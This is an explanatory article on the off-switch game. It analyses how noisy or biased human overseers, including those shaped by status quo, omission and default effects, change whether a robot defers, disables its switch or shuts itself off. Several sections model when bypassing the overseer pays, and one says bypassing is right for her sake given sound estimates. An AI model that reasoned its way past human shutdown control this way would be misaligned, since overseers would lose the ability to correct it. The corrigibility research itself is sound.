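# Biased and noisy overseers in AI shutdown decisions

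## The off-switch game and two kinds of human error

The off-switch game is a game-theoretic model in which a robot chooses whether to let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and concluded that a robot meant to serve a human has reason to let her switch it off when it is unsure what she wants and her decisions track her interests closely enough. People make two kinds of error in such decisions. Some errors are random and fall on either side of the right answer, while others go in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up. Theoretical work on the off switch has so far dealt mostly with random errors.

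A robot with a fixed goal may resist shutdown even if it has no instinct to survive, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) list four remedies that researchers have proposed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Designers could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off. The off-switch game studies the fourth remedy, which is to leave the robot uncertain about what humans want while it believes that humans know.

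### The rules and the payoffs

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the overseer, the human who holds the switch. U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U but cannot simply write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's goal is to get her as much value as it can.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human by acting without giving her the chance to switch it off, for example by disabling the switch. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off. A shutdown is worth 0, whether she or the robot causes it.

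| The robot's move | Value if the overseer presses the switch | Value if she allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better of the two alternatives. If π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, then

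Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by how likely it considers it. The robot should defer when Δ is above zero. When Δ is below zero, it should bypass the overseer if it expects the action to do good on balance, and switch itself off if it expects harm.

In an invented example, the robot assigns a 70% chance to its action being worth +10 and a 30% chance to its being worth −10. Bypassing the overseer is then worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. An overseer who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 7 on average, and Δ is 7 − 4 = 3.

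### An overseer who makes no mistakes

In the off-switch game, a rational overseer allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is below zero. Deferring to her cannot leave the robot worse off, because she stops only those actions that the robot would itself reject if it knew what she knows. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good loses nothing by deferring, since she lets good actions go ahead and saves it from a mistake in the remaining 1% of cases. This result depends on the link between the press and U. Suppose that lightning cuts the robot's power in one case out of ten, whatever the action is worth. In the invented case, exposure to the lightning leaves the robot with nine tenths of the 4 it would get by bypassing, or 3.6, so Δ is −0.4. When a press is independent of U, the robot's expected value is a weighted average of the value of acting and the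 value of doing nothing, which never exceeds the larger of the two. The robot therefore has no reason to wait for such a press, and usually has a reason not to.

The proof for the rational overseer gives both the sign and the size of Δ, the robot's incentive to defer. Δ is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off when U is positive and the expected harm it would cause by bypassing her when U is negative. In the invented case these are 7 and 3. As long as the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both amounts are above zero and deferring is the only best move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. They find that when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, Δ grows as the curve widens and shrinks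 as its centre moves away from zero.

The robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain of U. A robot that is certain learns nothing from the press, so it breaks even by deferring to a rational overseer and loses by deferring to one who might err. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a set of her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from them. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that reduced the data to a single best estimate never deferred. Only robots with some measure of their own uncertainty did.

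The result also assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a robot may delete files on a human's computer. Only the human knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the robot has checked which of the two the deletion code works on. Whether she presses the switch can reflect only what she knows, and even if she is perfectly rational, the best joint plan can have the robot sometimes not ask her. Another assumption is that the human's choice about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats deference as dependent on where the robot gets its information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends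 the choice between acting and asking to many successive states and includes the off-switch game as a special case. In that model, the robot's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about U.

### A noisy overseer

Strict rationality is a lot to ask of a human, and "The Off-Switch Game" gives an example where nobody would assume it. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The paper argues that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. What the car should do is clear, so a press would resolve little uncertainty, and a toddler who noticed something wrong with the driving could hardly work out what it was or respond sensibly. The difficulty is the toddler's limited reasoning, and the paper adds that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Whether the robot should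 defer in the game therefore depends on both how unsure it is and how reliable the person is.

To put a number on reliability, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational overseer: someone who chooses better options more often, and whose mistakes are rarer the more they cost. Her chance of allowing an action is

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β is the noise level. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as β grows without limit she comes to flip a coin over every action. The symbol is a trap for anyone who reads further in this literature. Many papers on learning from human feedback, including Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use β for the opposite quantity, so that a high β there means a highly rational person.

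The formula makes several assumptions about the overseer. She has no bias towards allowing or blocking, so when U is 0 she allows the action exactly half the time, and she is as likely to block an action worth +10 as to allow one worth −10. She also errs much less often as the stakes rise. She errs 27% of the time when the amount at stake equals β, about 5% of the time at three times β, and less than 1% of the time at five times β. Her probability of allowing the action depends only on U and β. Who proposed the action, what would have happened without it and when its benefits arrive matter only if they change U.

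In the invented case, an overseer with β = 5 decides correctly 88% of the time, and Δ drops from 3 to about 1.8. With β = 20 she is right only 62% of the time and Δ falls to about −0.8, so the robot does better by bypassing her. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that if the robot's belief about U is a bell curve centred on zero, so that it leans neither for nor against acting, deferring remains optimal however noisy the overseer is.

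The Boltzmann model is popular both because it is convenient and for theoretical reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two of the theoretical reasons: the model is the most random distribution of choices that still fits certain constraints from observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent who has to spend energy to find out which option is best. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still call it the standard model of human decision-making. Benavoli and colleagues mostly model noise by adding a bell-curve error to the value of each option, which likewise makes the choice random between equal options and nearly certain when the difference is large. Wängberg and colleagues think Boltzmann choices and bell-curve beliefs are often unnatural. Their version of the game allows any belief, and an error rate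 that differs between good actions and bad ones.

### Noise and bias

Noise is random error that varies from one decision to the next, with no consistent direction. Bias is error that recurs in a predictable direction for a given kind of case. If someone weighs 70 kilos, a noisy bathroom scale might show 69, then 71, then 70, while a biased one might show 72 every time. The comparison comes from an essay by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes.

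An overseer can be noisy or biased. A noisy overseer may stop a mildly useful action on Monday and allow the same action on Tuesday. A biased overseer who sees every proposal as two units worse than it is will wrongly stop that action on both days, though she will never let a harmful one through. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model human investors, similarly divides departures from the best choice into random errors and systematic deviations.

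The difference matters wherever machines learn from people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concerns the human ratings that developers use to train language models. It notes that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but systematic errors push the result in one direction and standard training does not remove them.

The distinction between bias and noise depends on the pattern of a person's decisions, not on what causes it. Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that random noise in a person's reasoning can itself produce systematic errors. For example, if something never occurs, a noisy count of it can err only upwards. They trace four well-known biases in probability judgement to noise, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. By the definition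 above, an overseer is biased if her decisions lean consistently one way, even when noise in her reasoning causes the lean.

The human can also be biased and noisy at once. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who chose noisily based on a distorted estimate of value. They point out that no positive β makes such a person Boltzmann-rational with respect to her true interests.

Four biases are clearly relevant to an off switch, and each violates part of the Boltzmann model. A preference for the default draws the overseer towards whatever happens if she does nothing, so she no longer chooses between the options with equal probability when U is 0. Loss aversion makes her give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so her errors are no longer symmetric. Short-sightedness makes her give too much weight to what happens soon, so she responds to something other than U. Horter and colleagues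 list loss aversion and short-sightedness among the biases that may distort the preferences people express when they rate AI outputs. Over-trust in machines, which means accepting a machine's proposal without adequately checking it, can keep mistakes common even when the stakes are high, because an overseer who hasn't checked the proposal doesn't know what the stakes are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not claim to cover these biases. They describe human decision-making as complex and hard to model, and call their noisy overseer "a very simple kind of suboptimality". They leave the case where the robot's model of the human is wrong to future work, and suggest searching for robot policies that are robust to a whole class of human policies. Wängberg and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues loosen the assumptions about error, but neither group solves the game for any of the four biases.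 The definition of Δ still applies because it holds for any π(U), so a biased overseer only requires replacing the Boltzmann curve with another. The published game lacks the right curve for each bias and an account of how the robot could tell which bias it faces.

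## How the direction of an overseer's errors changes the robot's choice

An overseer can misjudge a proposed action by switching the robot off when the action is good (a false shutdown) or by letting a harmful action go ahead (a missed shutdown). *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a study of when a human should override an autonomous agent, describes how intervening too often wastes the agent's autonomy and intervening too rarely allows harm.

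Random noise makes the overseer err in both ways, sometimes shutting the robot down wrongly and sometimes missing a shutdown that is needed, while a constant bias causes mainly one of these errors. The robot has a reason to bypass the overseer if she often shuts it down wrongly, and a reason to switch itself off without asking her if she often misses needed shutdowns.

### Two error rates and two conditions

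Let G be the robot's expected gain from good outcomes, which is the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is. Let L be the expected loss from bad outcomes, calculated the same way and written as a positive number. In the earlier case of an action worth either +10 or −10, G is 7 and L is 3. Let f be the rate of false shutdowns among good actions, and m the rate of missed shutdowns among harmful ones.

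A robot that bypasses the overseer gets all of the good and all of the harm, which is worth G − L. If it defers, she lets through a share 1 − f of the good and a share m of the harm, so deferring is worth (1 − f)G − mL. Switching itself off is worth 0. Subtracting gives two conditions:

- Deferring beats bypassing when (1 − m)L > fG.
- Deferring beats self-shutdown when (1 − f)G > mL.

The first condition holds if the overseer's presses prevent more harm than the good they destroy, and the second holds if she lets through more good than harm. The robot should defer if both hold. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of the two margins.

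Both conditions fit on one line:

m/(1 − f) < G/L < (1 − m)/f

The ratio G/L measures how strongly the robot favours acting. Above the upper limit, the robot bypasses the overseer, and below the lower limit, it switches itself off. It defers to the overseer only when G/L lies between the two limits, which is possible only if f + m is less than 1. This is a weak requirement, because an overseer with f + m = 1 is as likely to press for a good action as for a bad one.

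The direction of the overseer's errors determines which limit the robot can reach. If she only makes false shutdowns, the miss rate m is 0, so the lower limit is also 0 and the robot never gains by switching itself off unasked. If she only misses shutdowns, the robot never gains by bypassing her, because the false shutdown rate f is 0 and there is no upper limit. When both error rates equal e, the limits are e/(1 − e) and (1 − e)/e, so more noise narrows the range from both ends.

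The idea behind f and m, that the error rate depends on whether U is positive or negative, comes from Wängberg and colleagues. With only two options, an overseer can err only by picking the worse one. Wängberg and colleagues therefore represent any error-prone overseer as a random mixture of two consistent people, one who maximises the human's utility and one who minimises it. The probability of meeting each may differ between good and bad actions. The robot has no conflict with the maximiser, but it plays a zero-sum game against the minimiser, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. After averaging over these possibilities, the robot needs to know only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the overseer's reliability in each case.

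The printed formulas contain mistakes, so readers who want to use this result would do better to derive it from the payoffs. The main theorem counts the harmful actions that the overseer correctly stops as a loss from deferring, when it should count those she wrongly allows, as its proof does. A corollary gives a condition for preferring to bypass her, but neither of its two terms can be positive, so no robot could meet it. The paper's verbal explanation agrees with the proof and with the conditions above.

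The rates f and m include errors from any cause, including those of an overseer who reasons perfectly but lacks information, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives the example of a robot that has physically inspected its workspace and knows of dangers that its supervisor cannot see.

### Three overseers who err equally often

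To apply the two conditions, suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so G = 8, L = 4, and bypassing the overseer is worth 4. Three imperfect overseers each decide wrongly in 20% of all cases. The first is noisy in both directions. The second is over-cautious and stops every bad action but also a quarter of the good ones. The third never presses the switch.

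| Overseer | f | m | Good lost | Harm let through | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Noisy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Over-cautious | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Never presses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An overseer's 80% accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whether the robot should ask her. A missed shutdown here loses 20 and a false one loses 10, so the overseer who makes only false shutdowns is the most useful of the three. She can also be wrong more often before the robot does better by bypassing her. That happens once the error rate passes 1/3 under symmetric noise, but under pure over-caution only once f passes 0.5, when she is wrong in 40% of all cases.

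If an overseer's only error is allowing harmful actions, bypassing her is never strictly better than deferring to her. Even if she catches only one harmful action in a hundred, deferring is worthwhile because she never stops a good one. If she catches none (m = 1), the robot is indifferent, because she approves everything and the result is the same either way.

That tie, and so the claim that permissiveness never leads to a bypass, holds only if asking carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues add a communication penalty to the game and find that a robot certain of the human's utility then always avoids her supervision, even if she is rational. Here, if asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, Δ falls to 1.1 for the noisy overseer, 1.5 for the over-cautious one, and −0.5 for the one who never presses. A permissive overseer is then worth asking only if m is below 0.875.

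The effect of the overseer's bias reverses if the robot expects its action to do more harm than good. Suppose the action is worth +20 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8, so that G = 4 and L = 8. Bypassing the overseer is now worth −4, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off for 0. An over-cautious overseer cannot make deferring worse than that, because the robot still gets 0 even if she blocks everything. A permissive overseer can, because deferring to her is worth 4 − 8m, which is negative once m exceeds 0.5. The robot then switches itself off without asking. The limit for symmetric noise is again 1/3.

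For humans, it is worse for the robot to bypass its overseer than to switch itself off. A robot that switches itself off is no longer useful for the task, but nobody has lost control of it. Bypassing the overseer takes the decision away from her, and the robot does this when it is fairly confident and she is too careful. In the model, bypassing her is still the right thing to do for her sake, provided the robot's estimates of G and L are sound.

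The robot's estimates may be wrong. Suppose the robot in the first example believes that the chance of harm is 5% when it is really 20%, so it works with G = 9.5 and L = 1. It expects the over-cautious overseer's presses to destroy 2.375 of good and prevent only 1 of harm, so it bypasses her and gets 4 on average, when deferring would have brought 6. It would also bypass the noisy overseer, but it would still defer to a permissive one with m = 0.5, because she never stops a good action. An overconfident robot therefore bypasses precisely those overseers who sometimes stop good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that a robot too sure of its own evaluations will be hard to correct.

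### When large and small actions meet different errors

Wängberg and colleagues say that their result covers any pattern of human error, but the formula needs one more assumption. It multiplies the overseer's reliability on good actions by the average value of a good action, which is correct only if she is as likely to block a slightly useful action as a very useful one. An overseer who allows only actions above some threshold of usefulness is more likely to block the slightly useful ones.

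Suppose that the good actions in the first example are worth either +2 or +18, with equal probability, so that their average is still 10. An overseer who allows only actions worth more than 5 blocks half of the good actions, so her f is 0.5. Deferring to her is worth 7.2, rather than the 4 calculated from f alone, because the good actions she blocks carry only a tenth of the total value. Bypassing her is worth 4, so Δ is 3.2. A second overseer is alarmed by ambitious proposals, so she allows the +2 actions and blocks the +18 ones. Her f is also 0.5, but deferring to her is worth 0.8 and Δ is −3.2.

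The two conditions hold for any overseer if f is instead defined as the share of G that false shutdowns destroy, and m as the share of L that missed shutdowns fail to prevent. But calculating those shares requires knowing how the overseer's decisions vary with U.

### Combining a threshold with noise

A simple description has two parameters. The overseer perceives U with a random error that follows a bell curve of standard deviation τ, and she allows the action if what she perceives is greater than b. Her probability of allowing it is

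P(allow) = Φ((U − b)/τ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The noise is τ, and the threshold shift b is the bias: above 0 she is over-cautious, below 0 over-permissive. With b = 0 this is close to the Boltzmann model, and the two curves nearly coincide when τ is about 1.7 times β.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to this overseer too, although their own example is the Boltzmann one. Let the robot's belief about U be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for bell curves splits the value of deferring, E[π(U) · U], into μ times the average probability that she allows the action, plus σ² times the average slope of π. Subtracting the better alternative, which is μ or 0, leaves

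Δ = σ² · E[slope of π] − |μ| · P(correction).

A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess: a press if μ is positive, and permission to act if μ is negative. Putting the two-parameter overseer into the theorem gives a formula that the paper does not contain but that follows from it directly:

Δ = (σ²/S) · φ((μ − b)/S) − |μ| · P(correction), with S² = σ² + τ².

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. P(correction) is Φ((b − μ)/S) if μ is zero or more, and Φ((μ − b)/S) if μ is negative.

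The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were just as frequent but unrelated to U. The first term is what it gains because they are related to U. It depends on how much more readily she allows better actions, averaged over the values of U the robot considers likely. If she would almost certainly give the same answer for all of those values, this term is close to zero, however good her judgement is in other cases. The theorem also implies that the robot never gains by deferring unless she is, on average, more willing to allow better actions. An overseer with a shifted threshold always meets this condition.

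Take a robot that leans mildly towards acting, with μ = 1 and σ = 2.

| Overseer | b | τ | Gain from information | Loss from corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | 0 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| Over-cautious | 2.04 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | about 0 |
| Over-permissive | −2.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The robot stops deferring when the overseer's noise reaches τ ≈ 3.3 or her over-caution reaches b ≈ 2.04. Noise has this effect mostly by making her decisions less informative. Over-caution at that level leaves the information term unchanged but more than doubles how often she presses the button, so the robot loses more to interruptions.

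Extreme over-caution can also do more damage than extreme noise. As noise grows without limit, the overseer becomes equally likely to approve or block any action, and Δ approaches −0.5, so deferring loses the robot half of what it expects from acting. As her bias toward caution, b, grows without limit, she blocks everything and Δ approaches −1, so deferring loses the robot all of that expected value.

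For a noise-free overseer, Δ is positive whenever b is 0 or below, because she stops only actions worth less than b, all of which are harmful. But Δ shrinks quickly as b falls. At b = −5 it is below 0.01, and even a small penalty for asking would cancel it.

The pattern reverses when the robot favors not acting. With μ = −1, it defers to a noise-free overseer however cautious she is, but switches itself off if she is too permissive, with b below about −2.04. If μ is 0, corrections cause no loss on average, and Δ is positive for every b and τ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported this result for noise, and the formula extends it to a constant bias.

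### Bias can offset noise

A noisy overseer can be better if she is also biased. For the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, noise of τ = 4 is too much when b = 0, and Δ is about −0.06. If the same overseer has a permissive bias of b = −2, Δ rises to about +0.03. She still misjudges actions as badly as before, but she presses only when something looks clearly wrong, so her presses are more likely to be justified.

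The formula gives b = −μτ²/σ² as the best threshold for each amount of noise. This is 0 for an overseer with perfect perception and −4 in this example, where Δ reaches about 0.06. An overseer who knew her perception was poor and agreed with the robot that actions of this kind are usually good would choose such a threshold deliberately. Statisticians would consider this a sensible use of background knowledge, even though her decisions lean in a predictable direction.

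A bias in the opposite direction makes noise more harmful. At τ = 2, the robot stops deferring once b passes about 1.41, compared with 2.04 without noise. Whether a bias helps or hurts therefore depends on whether it points the same way as the robot's expectation, and a designer who measures only the bias's size will miss this.

Greater uncertainty also makes the robot more willing to defer to an overseer who makes errors, and this effect is much stronger for noise than for over-caution. The table gives the largest amount of each that a robot with μ = 1 will accept before it bypasses the overseer, with the other set to zero.

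| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Over-caution accepted (b) | Noise accepted (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 12.9 |

Doubling σ from 2 to 4 roughly quadruples the noise that the robot accepts, but does not quite triple the over-caution.

Designers might try to keep a robot deferring to an over-cautious overseer by making it less sure of itself, but this can make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the effect of added uncertainty in a setting where the robot receives a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value for people when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

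### The signalling game and its symmetric errors

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which a better-informed player sends a message to a less-informed one, who then acts. In their example, a cook who wants a good risotto compares recipes with different amounts of butter, two at a time, and her choices are the message. The robot starts with a probability distribution over her possible taste curves and updates it on those choices. It then considers a new recipe, which it can make at once, pass over for her usual one, or propose to her and let her decide. Her errors can affect the game twice, because she may choose wrongly both when comparing recipes and when deciding on the proposal.

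They call such a person boundedly rational and model her limits in two ways. In the first, she perceives the value of each option with random error. If her usual recipe is worth exactly 0 and the robot knows it, their expression for deferring yields the two-parameter formula with b = 0, where τ² is twice the variance of the error on a single option. In the second, she cannot distinguish two options whose values differ by less than a fixed amount, so she selects both. Deferring then has two possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. A strict version of the robot's rule uses the lower value, and a lenient version uses the higher one. Their conclusion that the robot must be uncertain of her utility holds under either rule.

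Neither limit skews the human's errors in a particular direction. The blurred cook is as likely to overrate the new recipe as to underrate it, and the undecided cook favours neither dish. The paper broadens the account of human error but still covers only noise.

Benavoli and colleagues also object that Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility, which they find counterintuitive. It certainly is as psychology, since an over-cautious person who blocks a quarter of good actions isn't trying to harm herself when she blocks them. But the objection doesn't affect the robot's decision when there are only two options, because the worse choice has the same consequences whatever led to it. It would matter with three or more, because people who err usually pick a mediocre option, while a minimiser always picks the worst. Their other objection is that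 the robot in that model never learns from the human's behaviour. This is more serious for a study of bias, because a robot that only receives f and m as fixed numbers cannot discover that an overseer errs more in one direction.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The paper keeps both models of human limits and repeats the objection, now with the word "unrealistic". It still does not model a named bias, but it adds a new source of apparent noise. Someone with two conflicting aims, and no fixed rate of exchange between them, may be unable to rank two options. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she may weigh the aims a little differently each time and contradict herself. She then looks error-prone to the robot although she is fully rational, and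 the apparent noise is greatest where her aims conflict most. Because her weights scatter around the balance she intends, this error also has no preferred direction. The paper's remedy is to let her answer that she cannot compare the options.

In the newer paper, an overseer with several aims keeps the status quo unless the new action is better, so she tends to refuse when she cannot rank the two. An outside observer who scored her by a single utility might count some of those refusals as false shutdowns. Benavoli and colleagues treat them as rational, and they do not study how strong this tendency to refuse could become before the robot had no reason to ask her.

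They also propose a robot whose obedience to a shutdown command would not depend on the balance of f, m, G and L. Its utility has two layers, and complying with the command takes absolute priority over the task. They assume that human noise affects only the task layer, because an instruction to shut down is simple enough for an imperfect human to understand. But a person can understand the instruction and still give it too often. With G = 8 and L = 4, an over-cautious overseer with f = 0.75 makes deferring worth 2, against 4 for bypassing her, and the two-layer robot would still obey her. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of keeping control. The design offers no comparable protection against missed shutdowns, because the robot has no command to obey when an overseer fails to give one.

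## Overseers who favour the default or weigh losses more than gains

The two-parameter model takes the threshold shift b as given, so a designer who wants to use the model has to find the value of b. Research on two of the biases named earlier, the preference for the default and loss aversion, suggests values. Although both biases sound like caution, either can make an overseer allow harmful actions as well as refuse good ones. A preference for the default can have either effect just as easily, depending on how the robot asks. Loss aversion can make her allow harmful actions once she thinks of a half-finished task as hers.

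### Keeping things as they are and doing nothing

Status quo bias is a tendency to keep the current state of affairs, or to repeat an earlier decision, when something else would be better. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer inaction even when it leads to a worse result than acting would. The two are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually requires no action.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Each question had a neutral version and several versions that made one of the options the status quo. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. In the other versions the money is already in one of the four, and moving it costs next to nothing. No student saw two versions of the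 same question. Most options were chosen most often when they were the status quo, and least often when another option was. Pooling the answers gave a simple rule:

share choosing an option = 0.17 + 0.83 × (its share in the neutral version), if it is the status quo;

share choosing an option = 0.83 × (its share in the neutral version), if another option is.

If two options would otherwise split a group evenly, making one of them the status quo shifts the split to about 59 to 41 in its favour. The students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments were not paid for their answers, but the two researchers also found the bias in university employees' actual choices of health plans and retirement investments. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. The effect appeared in all but the question about car colour.

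These questions don't show whether people were attached to the current state or reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two by adding cases where things change unless somebody objects. Fifty students made five decisions, on matters such as loan repayments and library rules, in nine versions each. The versions independently varied which option was in force and which would result if the student did nothing. Some students chose differently in two versions that differed only in what would happen if they did nothing, and 72% of those conflicting choices favoured inaction. When the versions differed only in which option was in force, 51% of conflicting choices favoured the status quo, which is about chance. Students showed a preference for the status quo only when they had to act to get either option, and then 62% of conflicting choices favoured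 it.

For an off switch, this suggests that what happens when the overseer fails to respond matters more than whether the robot is already running.

People can be reluctant to act even when lives are at stake, at least in hypothetical choices. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 students considered a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself be fatal. They named the highest risk of death from the vaccine at which a government should still make vaccination compulsory. A vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 saves lives on balance, yet 23% of the students would accept no risk at all, and only 9% would accept a risk of 9 or 10 in 10,000. When asked to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted a risk of 9 in 10,000. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination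 decisions*, dispute that such results show omission bias.

The average effect across studies is moderate and uncertain. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between how people treat harmful acts and harmful omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions, which are the overseer's task, than for blame. It may also depend on a person's responsibilities. The vaccination paper mentions earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias and favoured action. A robot's overseer holds such a position, so students' answers may overstate her reluctance to act, and she may even favour action.

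### How strongly defaults affect choices

A larger body of research compares opt-out arrangements, in which something happens unless people decline it, with opt-in arrangements, in which it happens only if they ask for it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 participants. Opt-out arrangements raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The corresponding figure from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule is 17 points.

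The results varied a lot around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A robot that announces what it will do unless somebody stops it may well give both impressions.

Other estimates are lower or less certain. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 effects, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, including defaults, correcting for unpublished results cut the average effect from 0.58 to between 0.12 and 0.23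 and left the evidence for any average effect inconclusive.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such corrections assume true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work, yet 91% of the observed effects are positive. Researchers may have left the failures unpublished, or most nudges may work a little and a few very well. The published data are consistent with both explanations. The objection concerns nudges in general and does not settle the average effect of defaults. With results this varied, a designer would learn more from testing a particular shutdown interface than from any of these averages.

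Time pressure is one likely reason for the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found, in four experiments and a small meta-analysis, that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. An overseer with only a few seconds to stop a robot is therefore likely to be more influenced by the default than one with more time.

### One overseer and two interfaces

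The off-switch papers do not model a preference for the default, but their payoffs are enough to work out its effect. Suppose the overseer adds a bonus c to the outcome of doing nothing and otherwise judges U correctly.

If the robot runs unless stopped, doing nothing lets the action go ahead. The overseer allows it when U + c is above zero, so her threshold is b = −c, and she misses shutdowns for mildly harmful actions. If the robot waits for approval, doing nothing keeps it off. She approves only when U is greater than c, so b = +c, and she refuses mildly good actions. Such a refusal has the same result as a false shutdown. Her bias is equally strong in both arrangements, but the sign of b changes.

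The formula for Δ from the two-parameter model then gives the robot's best response. The table uses c = 2.5, no noise, and σ = 2 for the robot's uncertainty about U.

| Robot's estimate of U (μ) | Interface | b | Δ | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Runs unless stopped | −2.5 | 0.13 | Defer |
| +1 | Waits for approval | +2.5 | −0.17 | Bypass |
| −1 | Runs unless stopped | −2.5 | −0.17 | Switch itself off |
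| −1 | Waits for approval | +2.5 | 0.13 | Defer |

A robot defers to this overseer when the default agrees with the robot's leaning. When the default goes against that leaning, the overseer sides with the default so often that asking her isn't worthwhile. But if c is below about 2.04, the robot defers under both interfaces.

Requiring the robot to wait for approval is safer if the robot cannot bypass the overseer. In the game, however, it can, and a robot that expects its action to do good has more reason to bypass her when her silence counts as refusal. A robot that could pick the interface would choose the default that matches its own estimate. That is good for the overseer if the estimate is sound, but it removes much of her protection if the robot is overconfident.

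An overseer's bias towards inaction, a, can also oppose her bias towards the current state, s. Suppose a robot is already working, but its permission lapses every hour unless she renews it. Her threshold is then b = a − s, whereas for a working robot that carries on unless stopped it is b = −(a + s). Ritov and Baron's results suggest that s is small whenever doing nothing is possible, so a lapsing permission should make her over-cautious even though the robot is already running. An interface that forces her to press one of two buttons would remove a, but the 62% figure suggests that some of s would return.

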